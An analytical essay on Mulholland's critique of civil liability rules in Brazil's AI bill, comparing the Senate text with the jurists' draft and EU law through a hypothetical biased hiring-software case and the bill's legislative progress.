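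Mulholland thinks this ruling confirms that judges are having to fill a gap in the law. The court had to work out how careful a commercial user of generative AI must be, and how to divide responsibility between user and developer. She adds that the actor could hardly prove that his voice was in the training data. But he may not need to if the expert finds the voice in the advertisement recognisably his.

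She calls this general kind of harm "algorithmic harm", but the case fits her definition poorly. The definition requires the algorithm to be the decisive agent rather than a tool that people use, and here people chose to make an advertisement with a commercial tool. Her example of a credit system that keeps refusing loans to people of one ethnic origin fits better. Each refusal may look minor or even justified, and the pattern becomes visible only across many applicants.

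### The jurists' draft and the bill

The AI bill began as a draft by the Commission of Jurists (CJSUBIA), which delivered it to the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, in December 2022. Pacheco introduced it as a bill the following year. According to a 2024 report by the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, the Senate set up a temporary committee in August 2023 to examine the bills connected with the Commission's work. The liability chapter changed considerably before the Senate passed the bill in December 2024.

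| | Jurists' draft (articles 27 to 29) | AI bill (articles 35 to 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer cases | The Consumer Protection Code applies | The Consumer Protection Code applies |
| Other cases | Strict liability for high-risk and excessive-risk systems; presumed fault for the rest | The Civil Code and special laws apply; the judge weighs the system's autonomy and risk, and the kind of parties involved |
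| Several companies | For high-risk systems, each pays according to its part in the harm | The Civil Code's general rules apply |
| Burden of proof | Reversed for systems that are not high-risk | Reversed for any system if the victim is badly placed to prove her case or the system's workings make proof too onerous |

Article 28 of the draft also allowed a company to avoid liability by proving, for example, that it had not put the system into circulation or that the victim alone was to blame.

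Mulholland praises two provisions of the bill. Article 38 keeps companies liable for harm during supervised trials of new systems, which prevents what she calls a "zone of irresponsibility". She considers Article 37, on the burden of proof, the chapter's most significant innovation, though incomplete. Congress has not said how opaque a system must be before the burden shifts, and she worries that victims who can afford technical experts will benefit more than those who can't.

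She describes article 37 as merely allowing a judge to reverse the burden of proof, which understates it. Under the LGPD a judge *may* reverse the burden, but article 37 is worded so that the judge *will* do so once its conditions are met. She also contrasts the article with the general law, which she treats as silent on reversal, although the Civil Procedure Code already allows it when proof is excessively difficult.

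### A rejected job applicant

The difference between the texts is easiest to see outside consumer law. A company might use a supplier's software to screen job applications and reject a woman who suspects the software of marking women down. She isn't a customer of either business, so the Consumer Protection Code probably doesn't apply, though she might have a separate claim under the LGPD.

The jurists listed recruiting and screening candidates among the high-risk uses, so their draft would make liability strict. An applicant would still have to show that the bias harmed her, since a fair system might also have rejected her. The draft reversed the burden of proof only for systems that were not high-risk, so the general rules of procedure would apply on this point.

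Under the bill, the judge would have to choose between the Civil Code's ordinary fault rule and its strict liability for risky activities. A judge who gives weight to the system's risk may choose strict liability, which would leave the applicant about as well off as under the draft. Another might think that selecting staff is not a dangerous activity and require fault. Even then, article 37 would probably make the company prove it had taken care, because the applicant can't inspect the software.

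So the bill's less favourable outcome is close to presumed fault. A company that tested its software thoroughly and still missed the bias would pay damages under the draft but might avoid liability under the bill. That leaves victims worse off, and neither side can know in advance which rule the judge will choose. On causation, however, the applicant is better off under the bill, because article 37 covers every element she would otherwise have to prove.

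### Algorithmic causation

Mulholland first objects that the bill does not deal with "algorithmic causation", her term for the causal relation between how an algorithmic system works and harm. She wants judges to consider three things instead of trying to reconstruct the event: how likely a given configuration of the system is to produce that category of harm, whether the risk was foreseeable when the company developed or operated the system, and how much each company contributed.

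Mulholland bases this argument on the presumption of causation from her 2009 book. A chatbot uses calculated probabilities to select what comes next, so the same question can produce different answers. A court that presumes causation also relies on probability, usually from statistics. Mulholland sees a "structural homology" between the two and suggests that it could support a new theory, "stochastic liability".

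The parallel is weaker than it looks. A court needs to know how often harm follows from using a chatbot and how often it would have happened anyway, and the chatbot's probabilities for the next piece of text don't provide either figure. A victim can face the same problem of proof with a fixed credit-scoring formula that has no randomness.

The statistics may also be too weak to help the people she wants to help. Suppose the hiring software invites 30 of every 100 qualified men to interview but only 18 of every 100 equally qualified women. At the men's rate, 12 more women would have had an interview, so the bias explains only about 15% of the 82 rejections. If the judge may presume causation only when its probability exceeds 50%, as in her 2009 method, every rejected woman loses. The presumption would help them only if the software invited more than 59 of every 100 men while still inviting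 18 women.

Causation can be tested better in software than in most industrial accidents. An expert can resubmit the applicant's own CV with only her sex changed, and repeat the test many times if the results vary. This produces evidence about her own case, provided the company has kept the version of the software that rejected her. Article 37 gives the company a reason to keep it, because missing evidence would count against the company. The jurists' draft also had no theory of algorithmic causation, so this objection is not a reason to prefer the draft.

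The foreseeability criterion is also hard to reconcile with Mulholland's 2019 chapter, in which she wanted companies to pay even for dangers that nobody could have discovered. If foreseeability now helps decide causation, a company could argue in its defence that the danger was unforeseeable. She calls the concept a work in progress and does not explain how the three criteria combine.

### Many companies and lost incentives

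Her second objection concerns systems that many parties build and run. One company may develop a model, another train it, a third supply the computing infrastructure and a fourth use it. Mulholland thinks the Civil Code's rules on individual and joint liability were not designed for such systems. She prefers the draft's approach, under which each company pays according to its part in the harm.

This may be fairer to the companies, but it can be worse for the victim. If a judge put 60% of the responsibility for the rejected applicant's loss on the employer and 40% on a supplier that had since gone bankrupt, the applicant would recover only 60%. Under joint liability, she could claim everything from the employer, which would then have to pursue the supplier. Mulholland herself favoured this approach for group liability in 2009. In its comments to the Senate, the consumer organisation Idec (2024)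 asked for strict and joint liability for all AI systems.

Mulholland's third objection is that the bill weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Under the draft, a company knew it would pay for the harm its high-risk system caused, so it had a reason to assess and monitor the system beforehand. She believes the bill reduces liability to compensation after the event.

She overstates what the bill removes. As Brasil de Fato (2024) reported when the Senate passed it, the bill still sorts systems by risk and imposes different rules on each class. A comparison on the Brazilian Senate's website lists algorithmic impact assessments among the bill's contents, so companies would still have to assess risk. The bill does drop the automatic link between a system's risk class and strict liability, and a company may care more about that link than about paperwork for a regulator.

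How much the link would achieve is uncertain. Mulholland writes that companies would assess and document risks to avoid or reduce their liability. That works under presumed fault, because good records help a company show that it was careful. Under strict liability, good records do not excuse the company, and its incentive to assess risks is that it would have fewer accidents to pay for. That incentive depends on victims winning their cases, and the employer would pay nothing if none of the 82 rejected women could prove causation.

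### Whether Brazil needs special rules

Tepedino and da Guia Silva argued in a 2019 article that judges can usually fit existing law to AI. Mulholland quotes them in a footnote but does not answer them in detail. Her main reply is that case-by-case interpretation produces contradictory rulings and leaves people unsure of their rights, though she also says a special law is not necessarily better than the general one.

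The cases she opens with support Tepedino and da Guia Silva's argument more than hers. In Brazil, the Raine case would almost certainly have been a consumer case. The jurists' draft left such cases to the Consumer Protection Code, so the parents would have faced the same dispute over causation under the draft, the bill or the present law.

The voice actor's case is not a consumer case, so the draft could have made some difference. If speech generation did not count as high-risk, the law would have presumed the association's fault. But that presumption would not have settled the open question, which was whether the voice was his. The appeal court sent that question to an expert under existing law, much as Tepedino and da Guia Silva would expect. One ruling is not enough to tell whether other courts would do the same, and Mulholland's concern about inconsistency is reasonable, though the hiring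 example supports her better than either lawsuit.

Senators are also considering a reform of the Civil Code that includes a chapter on AI. One suggested wording on the Senado Federal site would require a natural or legal person to be liable for full compensation. Because the bill sends most non-consumer cases to the Code, the reform could matter as much to victims as the bill's own chapter.

### The European comparison

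Mulholland contrasts the bill with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which classifies systems by risk. The Brazilian bill takes a similar approach to risk classification. But the Act is a poor model for liability because it imposes duties on companies and fines for breaching them, and leaves compensation to other laws.

The jurists' draft more closely resembles a 2020 resolution in which the European Parliament asked for strict liability for high-risk AI and presumed fault for other systems. Parliament's proposal never became law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a more modest directive, which kept fault liability but would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and its system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

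The EU did adopt a new product liability directive in 2024. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. This rule is closer to article 37 of the Brazilian bill than to the jurists' draft. The directive would not help the rejected applicant, because it does not compensate for discrimination alone.

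### Industry, Congress and the bill's future

Mulholland argues that the change to the draft serves, at least implicitly, economic interests opposed to stricter liability. She cites regulatory capture, the theory that industries can end up shaping the laws meant to control them. In late 2024 Brasil de Fato named the industry confederation CNI, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents, but did not report what they wanted on liability. Mulholland infers the interests from the content of the liability chapter and gives no evidence of lobbying on it. She also offers a more ordinary explanation, that Congress was being cautious and wanted to preserve continuity in the legal system.

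Mulholland's part in the lawmaking is unclear. The Commission of Jurists included her co-editor Ana Frazão, Danilo Doneda of Legalite and Filipe Medon Affonso, whose dissertation on harm by AI she had examined. She mentions no role in the Commission and no testimony to it or to Congress. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has had the bill since March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Its special committee held twelve public hearings between May and September that year, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) summarised, but it is uncertain whether she spoke at any of them.

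The deputies have repeatedly postponed a decision. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said in June 2026 that progress depended on talks with the Senate. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. By July the vote had been delayed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to the latest dated account, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Its exact position in early December is unclear. If the deputies amend the text, it goes back to the Senate, so Congress could still rewrite the liability chapter.
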